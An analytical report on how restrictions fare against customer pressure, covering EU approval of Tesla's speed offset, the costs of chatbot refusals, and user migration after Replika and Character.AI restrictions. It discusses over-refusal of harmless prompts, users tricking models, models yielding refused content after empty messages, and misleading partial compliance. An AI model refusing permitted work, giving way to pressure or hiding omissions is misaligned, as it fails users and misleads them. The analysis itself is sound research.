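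Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for TRV, the Swedish transport administration, understood that Sweden would vote to approve Tesla's supervised self-driving system only if the company removed the speeding function. The agency that casts Sweden's vote said it was still forming a position.

In September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, called on the Commission and the member states to reject both functions, in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). It had also objected to how the decision would be made. Tesla had applied under a procedure for new technology that does not fit existing rules. The applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as those rules require, and national officials then vote in a committee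 that meets in private. ETSC complained in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that outside groups had no formal way to question the proposal.

If the committee votes to approve Tesla's exemption, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years. Every other manufacturer could then use the technology without applying for its own exemption.

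#### What Tesla gave up

Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* reports that the German ministry offered a compromise in a statement on 6 October. It backed EU-wide approval if the system could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, accepting that going slightly over the limit can sometimes help traffic flow. According to the ministry, Tesla also offered to rename the system because German regulators considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

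*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10%. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the offset now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car and that the other speed functions are off by default. A driver who wants to go 10% over must therefore select the offset on every journey, much as Marta must switch off ISA. According to RDW, the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

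ETSC did not get the outright rejection it had asked for, and a car that can do 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone does not meet Sweden's reported condition. But Finland, previously a doubter, recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). By late November, 12 of the 27 member states were in favour, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Approval requires 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU-wide decision was still open in early December, and the committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

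The dispute is unusually direct evidence that a regulator can keep a restriction in place when a company wants to relax it. Tesla sells American drivers a mode called Mad Max that can go far over the speed limit, but has never offered it in Europe. It then gave up most of the European speed offset too. European customers pay €99 a month for the system, so access to the whole EU market was presumably worth more to Tesla than the goodwill of drivers who wanted to go 50% over the limit.

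Regulators had leverage because Tesla needed their approval before it could sell the system across the EU. They might have found it much harder to remove a function that millions of drivers already used. The result was still a small loosening, since the approved car can exceed the speed limit by itself if the driver asks it to.

### Whether limiters will become compulsory

As of 2 August 2026, EU law guaranteed drivers an off switch for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) and the ability to exceed the limit. Press reports have claimed that the EU will make limiting ISA compulsory by 2030, but the law contained neither that requirement nor that date. The Automotive Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in December 2025 to simplify vehicle rules, had not changed the law's ISA requirements by 2 August 2026.

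The Commission might be able to narrow the choice of feedback by rewriting its own technical rules, although Parliament or the Council could block this within two months. To remove the off switch or the override, it would have to propose a change to the law, which Parliament and the Council would both have to approve.

The next chance for such a proposal is a review due by 7 July 2027. The Commission must report on whether the safety systems work as intended, how many vehicles have them and how convenient they are for users. For ISA, it must also examine accuracy and errors in real driving, and it may propose new legislation. The review could lead to stricter rules if the data show that drivers ignore the sound, or to milder ones if false warnings lead them to turn the system off.

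Making limiters compulsory by 2030 would also require an unusually fast timetable. Parliament and the Council adopted the current law in November 2019, and it began to apply to all new cars in July 2024, more than four and a half years later. Even if they agreed on a stricter law by the end of 2027, with the same delay, limiters would not be compulsory in all new cars until mid-2032.

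## What a refusal costs an AI provider

Users can rarely turn off a chatbot's guardrails, so a provider that refuses a request risks losing the user. AI companies could use their subscription records to measure how often this happens, but they do not appear to have published such figures. The public evidence comes from chat logs, votes and experiments, none of which directly measures lost customers.

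### The same prompt, refused and answered

Comparing refused conversations with answered ones can greatly exaggerate what refusals cost. People who send risky prompts get more refusals, but they are also less likely to continue whatever the reply. An example with invented numbers shows the problem:

| Prompt | Model's reply | Conversations | Users who sent another message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent story | Refused | 80 | 12 (15%) |
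| Violent story | Answered | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Rude joke | Refused | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Rude joke | Answered | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Overall, 21% of users continued after a refusal and 44% after an answer, a gap of 23 percentage points. But among users with the same prompt, a refusal lowered the share who continued by only 5 points. Most of the gap arises because the model usually refused the violent story prompt, and users with that prompt seldom continued whether or not it refused.

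Kireyev used the randomness in models' replies to compare similar conversations in real chat logs. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 opened with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and answered once. Chance largely decided which conversations got a refusal, much as random assignment does in an experiment.

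Exact copies are too rare to use alone, so Kireyev also used similar prompts. Software converted each opening message into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, and an OpenAI moderation tool scored its risk. A statistical model then used similar prompts to predict how likely each refused user would have been to continue if they had received an answer. For one of the refused cartoon requests, the prediction was 29%. That user stopped, so the conversation counted as 29 percentage points below expectation. If the user had continued, it would have counted as 71 points above. The estimated effect of a refusal on whether users continue is the average of these differences, corrected for errors in the predictions.

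The outcome measured was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. The logs covered 354,127 English conversations with 15 models between 2023 and mid-2025, on a research demonstration site and a free chatbot. The estimates use only prompts with at least a slight risk score, where most refusals occur.

### How much refusals cut conversations short

Kireyev analysed 19 combinations of a model and a sample of users, and 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, refusals clearly made users less likely to continue. The percentages in this table are worked out from the published estimates and counts:

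| Model and sample | Risky prompts refused | Users who would continue if answered | Users who continued when refused | Estimated change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky prompts | 4% | 34% | 17% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts | 16% | 28% | 14% | −13.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky prompts | 9% | 31% | 21% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), risky prompts | 13% | 10% | 7% | −2.9 |
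| GPT-4o (August 2024), general use | 9% | 18% | 10% | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-33b, general use | 8% | 30% | 18% | −11.9 |
| Vicuna-13b, general use | 24% | 30% | 22% | −7.1 |

A refusal from the original GPT-4 roughly halved the chance that the user would continue. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced it by nearly 30%. That was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, partly because few of those users would have continued even without a refusal.

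The other six cases showed no clear effect. One was a model without safety training, and three were small, cheap versions of OpenAI's models. For GPT-3.5, the estimated effect was an 8.2-point rise, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise.

The cost of each refusal seems to have shrunk across the three GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 points to 9.8. This is uncertain because the true figure for the first release could be as low as 6.5 points, and the users may also have changed. The total cost also depends on how often a model refuses. By the figures in the table, refusals cut short about 7 of every 1,000 risky conversations with the first release, 22 with the second and 9 with the third. The total cost therefore roughly tripled with the second release, even though each refusal seems to have cost less, and then fell with the third.

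The method could mislead if an unmeasured factor affects both the refusal and the user's next step, such as a phrase typical of people trying to trick the model. In six of the 13 cases, at least one version of the result would hold unless such a factor more than tripled the odds of a refusal. Identifying refusals also takes some judgment. When Kireyev used a different AI system to identify them, six of the seven clear effects remained, but the effect for Vicuna-13b became too small to distinguish from zero.

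All of these models are old by late 2026. The users were also unusual, since both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing what the models would do.

### Ending a conversation without leaving

A user who abandons a conversation may paste the same prompt into a new one. In the three largest samples, both conversations in 77–84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address, so many people sent nearly the same prompt more than once. In one pair, a user stopped after a refusal but continued in another conversation that month when the model answered the same question. Kireyev's measure counts the refused conversation as a loss, although the provider kept the user.

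Many users who continue after a refusal are still trying to get an answer, so continuing doesn't indicate satisfaction. Among users who wrote something after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request and 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into answering. About 8% complained, compared with 1% of users who had received an answer. In the GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, often with what it had just refused to provide. Kireyev therefore considers the estimates a conservative measure of how much refusals reduce satisfied use.

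Failures within a conversation could still drive users away permanently. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot. Of the users who gave up on it for good, about 45% did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. But a bank's customers can usually phone or visit a branch instead, and the study did not concern safety refusals.

A company could directly measure how refusals affect user retention by answering a random share of the requests it normally refuses and tracking which users stay. That would mean deliberately giving some people the help that the guardrail is meant to prevent.

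### Votes against refusals

Users judge refusals harshly when they can see another model's answer beside them. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Another AI model, which was right about 88% of the time in tests, sorted the replies into types:

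| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |

Ethical refusals did even worse against normal answers, winning 4% of the time. Users were more forgiving when a model declined for technical reasons, such as lacking access to current prices. Pasch suggests that users can feel judged by an ethical refusal, whereas a technical one only shows a limitation of the model.

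Ethical refusals won 15% of the time when the prompt concerned illegal activity, but only 7% when OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag the prompt. About 70% of ethical refusals were responses to unflagged prompts, which included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A company could therefore avoid much of the annoyance that refusals cause by refusing fewer harmless requests.

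Voting differs from buying a product, however. Voters see both replies, while someone with a single subscription may not know that another product would have answered. Changing products also takes more effort than voting, and customers judge a product on hundreds of replies rather than one. If a model refused on ethical grounds at the rate seen in this sample and otherwise gave normal answers, its overall win rate would fall from 36% to about 35.3%. It could make up that loss by being slightly better at everything else.

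*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same website to model the whole market. It concludes that strict moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. This is consistent with most users staying with the better product but taking a few requests elsewhere.

### Changing how the model refuses

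A company may be able to make refusals less off-putting to users without loosening its restrictions. In Pasch's data, refusals on ethical grounds won more votes when they were longer or engaged with the subject of the prompt. Kireyev found a similar pattern for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, where short refusals cut continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6, although the margins of error overlap. Models may also write longer refusals to some kinds of prompt than to others, so neither result proves that length itself helps.

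Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording in an experiment. They gave 480 people in the United States a question and an innocent or malicious reason for asking it, then showed them one of five kinds of reply:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- partial compliance, meaning general information without the details needed to act on it
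- a full answer.

Participants rated 3,840 replies on measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again. They liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also reports that earlier studies found users prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives.

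Participants were playing a role and did not need the information, so a vague reply may have satisfied them more easily than it would a real user. They also preferred full answers even when their assigned reason was malicious. Ratings like these can help a company choose how to refuse, but not which requests to refuse.

Partial compliance could also mislead users, which the ratings may not capture. The replies in the experiment were deliberately vague but seemed cooperative, and none included a notice that anything was missing. A user might rely on an incomplete answer without knowing it and trust the product less after finding out. A company could avoid this by telling users what the model left out, but that might bring back some of the annoyance.

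Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. One reason may be the reward models that developers use in training, which score possible replies so that the main model learns to produce the highest-scoring ones. The researchers also tested six reward models, which often ranked partial compliance lowest. OpenAI's newer training method for GPT-5, which rewards the model for helping as much as OpenAI's policy allows, might make partial compliance more common.

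Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a flagged request has gone to a weaker model. The company calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is plausible when the weaker model can handle the request, but Anthropic gives no user ratings to support it.

### When explanations stop helping

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether explanations still help when refusals are frequent. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States saw 18 factual questions with replies from an AI system. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, and the other replies were an even mix of correct and false answers. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

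The system refused in these cases because it could not answer, not for safety reasons. Pasch's results suggest people may react worse to a safety refusal, and criticising the request in the explanation could annoy them further.

With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore be least useful to people who are refused most often, such as a biologist whose questions keep triggering a classifier.

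Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. People who had seen the system refuse did not find its other answers more accurate. A company whose system refuses to answer to avoid mistakes may therefore get little credit from users.

Two refusals did not lower satisfaction with the other answers, at least within a session of about 17 minutes. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals. Replacing two average replies with refusals rated 1.91 would give 3.22, so the low ratings of the refusals account for almost the whole difference.

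### How often users meet refusals now

The lowest recent refusal rate comes from *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026). The researchers asked six models from American and Chinese companies about each of 400 books, using 17 different prompts per book. Half were books that people had asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict. The models refused in 30 of 40,800 replies, or 0.07%.

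The models mostly gave warnings instead of refusing. Warnings, such as a note about mature content, appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often in replies about the challenged books. Like an ISA system that only warns, they may irritate users but don't stop them.

The 0.07% refusal rate applies to a subject that AI companies barely restrict. The books are published and legal to discuss, and the prompts resembled questions from parents, teachers and librarians. One was a request for a neutral library catalogue note explaining why people had challenged a book, and none were requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The result shows that a controversial subject need not trigger refusals, but it doesn't measure how often models refuse in general.

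How often Anthropic's models refuse depends heavily on the subject. The company reports that Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias. At launch, however, Fable 5 diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, even though its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions overall. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. Refusals may therefore become more common in some fields as models become more capable, even if they become rarer elsewhere.

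The refusal rate also depends on who is asking. In Kireyev's logs from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini refused in about 2% of its replies to general users. In a sample from the same platform chosen for risky prompts, it refused in 14% of its replies.

Tests can also miss refusals that ordinary users see, because researchers often access models through developer interfaces. According to Lantern's summary of *Dual Standards*, a 2026 study of Gemini and ChatGPT, the companies' websites moderated 18% of replies, compared with 9% through Gemini's developer interface and 13% through ChatGPT's. A different method of detecting moderation gave 82% for the websites and 58% for the developer interfaces. The finding that the websites moderate more is therefore more reliable than either set of rates.

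### How large the total loss could be

Multiplying the refusal rate by the cost of each refusal gives a rough estimate of how many conversations end early. The middle row of this table uses measurements for GPT-4o in general use. The other rows combine figures from different sources to give a low and a high case:

| Case | Conversations with a refusal | Drop in continuation per refusal | Conversations cut short per 10,000 |
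|---|---|---|---|
| Low: refusal rate for the books | 0.07% | 7.6 points | About 0.5 |
| GPT-4o in general use | 3.6% | 7.6 points | About 28 |
| High: Fable 5's upper limit, original GPT-4's cost | 5% | 17.4 points | About 87 |

Even in the high case, refusals cut short fewer than 1% of conversations. That case probably overstates the loss for Fable 5, since its users usually get an answer from another model. The GPT-4o row leaves out refusals of prompts with risk scores near zero, but such refusals should be less common.

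The share of customers lost could be larger or smaller than the share of conversations cut short, because each customer has many conversations. Suppose a customer has 200 a year. At GPT-4o's rate, refusals would cut short about 0.55 conversations per customer each year. If one in 100 of these incidents led the customer to cancel, the company would lose about 0.55% of its customers in a year. If one in ten did, it would lose about 5.5%. No published study measures how often these incidents lead customers to cancel.

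It makes a large difference to the worked example, in which two chatbot companies earned 10 per user. Suppose every customer lost this way joined a less restrictive rival and nobody preferred the stricter product. A company would then gain by dropping its restriction first if the expected cost of doing so, *L*, were below about 0.05 per user in the first case or 0.52 in the second. A small risk of lawsuits or lost reputation could outweigh the gain in the first case, but the risk would have to be much larger in the second.

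Kireyev expects refusals to matter most to businesses such as companion apps and role-play platforms, whose users send more risky prompts. Many of them rent a model from a larger company and cannot change how readily it refuses. If refusals drive users away, these businesses may have to look for a less restrictive supplier.

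## Whether users move to less restricted AI products

Users often threaten to leave when a company tightens a restriction, but some stay, and others leave for a different reason. To prove that a restriction made users switch, a researcher would need usage figures for the restricted product and its rivals from before and after the change, and would have to account for changes in price, quality and publicity. None of the best-known cases fully meets that standard.

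### Telling migration from other losses

In a hypothetical example, companion app A has 10 million users when it bans romantic chat. Six months later it has 8 million, while app B, a less restricted rival, has grown from 4 million to 5.5 million. It looks as though 1.5 million people have moved from A to B.

But A was already losing 5% of its users every six months. It also introduced adverts at the same time as the ban, and similar apps lost 10% of their users when they introduced adverts. Meanwhile, other apps like B grew by 25%.

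| App | Users before | Expected after, without the ban | Actual users after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 8.55 million | 8 million | −0.55 million |
| B | 4 million | 5 million | 5.5 million | +0.5 million |

The ban therefore seems to have moved about half a million people, a third of the first estimate.

Even these totals don't show that the people who left A are the ones who joined B. Tracking individual users over time would show this, and would also identify people who use both apps. Zou's survey suggests that such people are common.

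Another check is to compare users affected by the restriction with users who aren't. If the ban on romantic chat drives people away, those who used A for romance should leave faster than those who used it to practise Spanish. Adverts probably wouldn't cause that difference, since they would annoy both groups.

### Replika and the end of erotic role-play

Luka's app Replika gives each user an AI companion. Paying customers could have sexually explicit chats with it until early 2023, when Luka removed the feature after a notice that it had violated EU transparency rules, according to *Hot Bot Turns Cold*. After the change, the companion answered sexual role-play with "let's change the subject".

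This restriction affected many customers' main use of the product. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), a Harvard Business School study, reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companion. The study treats the sudden change as a natural experiment and proposes that users thought the companion's identity had changed, and so reacted as people do when they lose someone close.

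The reactions on Reddit fit that account. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), summarizing the Harvard research, reports that the share of posts about mental health in Replika's forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. The abrupt timing makes the update a likely cause of the distress, but the increase is weak evidence of how many users left. People who posted still cared enough about Replika to discuss it, and the figure excludes anyone who cancelled without posting.

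Attachment to an AI companion could make users more or less likely to leave. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an earlier analysis of 582 Reddit posts, in which some users felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to. Someone who feels responsible for a companion may hesitate to abandon it, and no rival app can offer the same one. But if an update makes the companion seem like a stranger, the user has lost the main reason to stay.

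*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users often complained when they thought Replika or Character.AI had tightened restrictions. Posters often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly because those platforms allowed more erotic content and had more relaxed moderation. The posts are good evidence that some users wanted to switch, but they don't show how many did. Users also complained about deleted chats, limits on message length and difficulty reaching the company, so a looser content policy would not have satisfied all of them.

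In March 2023 Luka restored the old behaviour for customers who had joined before February. The reversal suggests that Luka worried about losing them, though it might also have wanted to relieve their distress. If the restriction drove people away, customers who joined just after the cutoff should have cancelled faster than those who joined just before it and could go back to the unrestricted companion, unless people miss a feature less when they have never had it. Luka's subscription records could show whether the later group cancelled faster.

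Growth at rival apps is weak evidence of migration because the whole market was expanding. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Replika at about 2 million monthly users and its rival Chai at about 6 million, but these figures don't show how either app's user numbers changed after Replika removed erotic role-play in the first quarter of 2023. Mobile revenue from companion apps reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That was more than 12 times the revenue in the same quarter of 2023. Revenue more than doubled each year on average, so a rival could have grown quickly without taking any users from Replika.

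### Character.AI and its missing users

Character.AI lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters or with characters other users have created. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) reported that teenagers would first be limited to two hours a day, which would shrink until the full ban on 25 November. The company also planned to check ages using biometric scans or government ID, which could put off adults too.

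Published figures suggest that the number of users fell a long way:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 20 million (around the ban's announcement) | About 12 million (October 2026 court filing) |
| Monthly subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August 2026) |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |

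The earlier user figure comes from eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The other figures come from a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, which Rijo (2026) examined in detail in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

If the two user counts are comparable, Character.AI lost 8 million monthly users. The ban can directly explain only about a quarter of that loss, because about 10% of the original 20 million users were under 18. State attorneys general similarly say that 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The true share could be higher if some teenagers gave a false age.

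But the counts may not be comparable. Rijo points out that it's unclear from the declaration whether the company measured the 12 million before or after the ban, and that the same document refers to "tens of millions of users". The web traffic data are also incomplete. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites an estimate of about 184 million website visits a month when the ban began. A matching figure for the following months, and figures for Chai and other rivals, would allow a rough version of the test.

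The company also changed much more than its age limit. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that it introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. To save money, it adapted open-weight models instead of developing its own. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) reports that some users complained of limits, adverts and worse conversations. An adult who left in 2026 might have been reacting to any of these changes.

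The ban ended the activity the teenagers came for, so their departure does not show whether people tolerate restrictions. It matters whether they gave up companion chat or continued it on another app, because if many continued, the ban moved some of the risk to companies that may be less careful. Finding out would require data on rival apps by users' age, which teenagers who lie about their age would distort.

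#### What the departures cost

Character.AI's revenue grew even though its user numbers seem to have fallen. The company credits marketing and other efforts for the rise in subscriptions. Many of the people who left may never have paid. The company also earned more from advertising to those who stayed.

Losing users might even have saved Character.AI money. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. With 12 million users, it spent about 58 cents per user on computing each month and brought in at most 44 cents. Every user was worth 10 in the worked example with two chatbot companies, but the average Character.AI user cost more than they brought in. A company in this position has little reason to loosen a restriction to keep people who neither subscribe nor bring in much advertising.

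Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the court filing, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the bankruptcy as a penalty for being too strict.

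The lawsuits began before the ban, when teenagers could still chat freely. In the worked example's terms, they were part of *L*, the expected cost of a looser product. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators also scared away investors, so *L* can include lost investment as well as damages and legal fees.

Character.ai will probably continue under a new owner. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million from a company called Smirks and Pangs. That is about $2.70 for each of the 12 million monthly users, though the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Adults will keep their characters and chat histories, which gives them a reason to stay, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

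### From ChatGPT to Claude

In early 2026 some consumers moved towards a company known for insisting on a restriction. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and a wave of consumers installed Claude, some in protest against OpenAI.

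Figures from Apptopia, which estimates how many people use apps, suggest that many newcomers stayed. Claude's monthly downloads fell 57% from their high of about 7.4 million in March 2026 to 3.2 million in August. Daily users peaked in June, and in August they were only 12.4% below that peak. If most people who installed Claude in March had soon deleted it, daily use would probably have peaked in the spring.

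However, these totals don't track individual users. Later arrivals could have replaced protesters who had left, and people who downloaded Claude may have kept using ChatGPT. The fall over the summer is also hard to interpret, since students use assistants less during the holidays and rivals were releasing new models. Among the 10% of Claude users who spent the most time on it, average time was back to its January level by August but still below its March high.

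Downloads alone can exaggerate how many users switch products, because publicity can lead many people to try a product without changing what they use every day. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, Grok's US downloads rose 16.6% from the previous month, but its daily users rose only 1.9%.

ChatGPT's growth had also slowed before the dispute. Perez (2025), in *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use*, reported that growth in new downloads weakened after April 2025 and that daily use had begun to level off by the autumn. Weak figures for ChatGPT in early 2026 would therefore not by themselves show that customers were punishing OpenAI.

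#### What the newcomers were choosing

Anthropic's two conditions did not restrict any consumer's own use of Claude, since consumers were not trying to run surveillance programmes. Consumers who liked the refusal approved of a restriction on someone else, much like the people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys who wanted others to own cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Their choice doesn't show that they would accept more refusals of their own requests.

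People who installed Claude in March may also have had other motives. They may have opposed the Trump administration, heard of Claude for the first time, or wanted a better coding assistant. Downloads in other countries could help separate these motives, because people there had less at stake in American politics and in the surveillance of Americans. A survey could also ask newcomers what they knew about the dispute when they installed the app, and check months later whether they still used it.

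The episode does show that a restriction can attract customers when it becomes a public symbol of a company's values. Most restrictions don't get that kind of publicity. A company that quietly tightens its biology classifier is unlikely to gain downloads, but the scientists whose questions it blocks will notice immediately.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction from those consumers, turning to suppliers that accepted its terms. Its motive is much clearer than that of a companion user who cancels after an update, because the dispute was about the restriction itself and the Pentagon stated its objection openly. The case is therefore strong evidence that an AI company can lose a major customer over a restriction, though it is only one case and politics also played a part.

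The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The label can shut a company's products out of military work. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

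The designation matters because a buyer that can punish a supplier as well as leave it puts much more pressure on restrictions. To extend the worked example, suppose one of the two chatbot companies also sells to a government for 50 a year, and the government demands that it drop a restriction. If the company refuses, it loses 50. If 4 consumers join because they admire the refusal, it gains 40, for a net loss of 10. But if the government also stops its contractors from using the product, and their business was worth another 30, the net loss rises to 40.

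The majority's reasoning may affect other companies. Any developer that runs its model on its own servers or supplies updates has some influence over how the model behaves. A government worried about that influence might prefer a model it can run and control itself, even if it has no objection to the developer's current guardrails.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. The developer cannot cut off a user, add a classifier to a downloaded copy, or force anyone to install a stricter version. Open-weight models could therefore offer a lasting way around restrictions if they are good enough.

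The best open-weight models are now close to the leading closed models. Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in some subjects, as Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

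A model three months behind is probably good enough for someone who wants a violent story or a romantic companion, so quality is unlikely to stop them from leaving. Inconvenience might, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Most people would have to use them through a company that runs them, and that company can add its own restrictions.

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters more for guardrails against rare but serious harm. If a closed model can help with a cyberattack but refuses, an equally capable open-weight model may be available about half a year later. The guardrail then mainly gives defenders time to prepare, unless open-weight developers find protections that still work after the model is downloaded.

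#### Why people choose them

Widespread use of open-weight models doesn't prove that people want fewer restrictions, because these models are also often cheaper. Character.AI adopted them to cut costs while tightening its rules for teenagers. Other businesses may choose them to keep data on their own computers or to avoid depending on one supplier.

Open-weight models also come with guardrails. Vicuna-13b, an open-weight model in Kireyev's logs, refused risky prompts more often than GPT-4o did.

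The kinds of requests people take to open-weight models are better evidence of demand for fewer restrictions. In Kireyev and Vitorino's market model, weaker open models can compete with strict closed ones for risky prompts. Price is unlikely to explain this, since the voters who compared the models' replies paid for neither. But voting takes less effort than changing products, so the votes are evidence of a preference that could lead people to switch, not evidence that they have switched.

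A stronger test would track which models people use on a service that offers many. If restrictions make users switch, a closed model that became stricter about violent fiction should lose requests for it to looser models but keep its requests for spreadsheet help. A price rise or a drop in quality would be more likely to move both kinds of request.

### Which customers put most pressure on a restriction

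Customers differ in how often a restriction binds, how much they lose by leaving, and how much their supplier loses when they do:

| Customer | When restrictions bind | What the customer loses by leaving | What the supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion user | Often, if they limit romance or role-play | A familiar companion and its chat history | Little, if the user does not pay |
| General consumer | Rarely | Little, especially if they already use two assistants | Perhaps one subscription |
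| Business | Depends on what it sells | The work of adapting its software to another model | The business and all of its users at once |
| Government | When it wants a use the supplier forbids | The work of replacing the product, perhaps in secret systems | A large contract, and possibly contractors' business |

Companion users seem to have the strongest personal reason to look for a less restricted product, but losing them may do a company little financial damage, depending on how it makes money. Replika relies on subscriptions and earns $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, according to Sacra, or roughly $12 to $15 per user. At its August 2026 peak, Character.AI was earning about $5 per user a year. Replika therefore had more revenue to lose from each user who left, and the people it restricted in 2023 were paying customers.

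General consumers are far more numerous, but most are rarely refused. When one takes a refused request to another assistant, the original company may keep the subscription and never learn of it. This puts less pressure on the company than a cancellation would, but it still weakens the protection because the user gets the answer from a less restricted product.

A business can move many people to a different model with a single decision. When Character.AI replaced its own models, millions of users were switched to different ones without choosing to. If a companion app changed suppliers because of a model's refusals, the old supplier would lose all of the app's traffic, including conversations its guardrails had never affected. But a bank that offers its customers a chatbot has little use for erotic role-play and may prefer a supplier whose model reliably refuses it.

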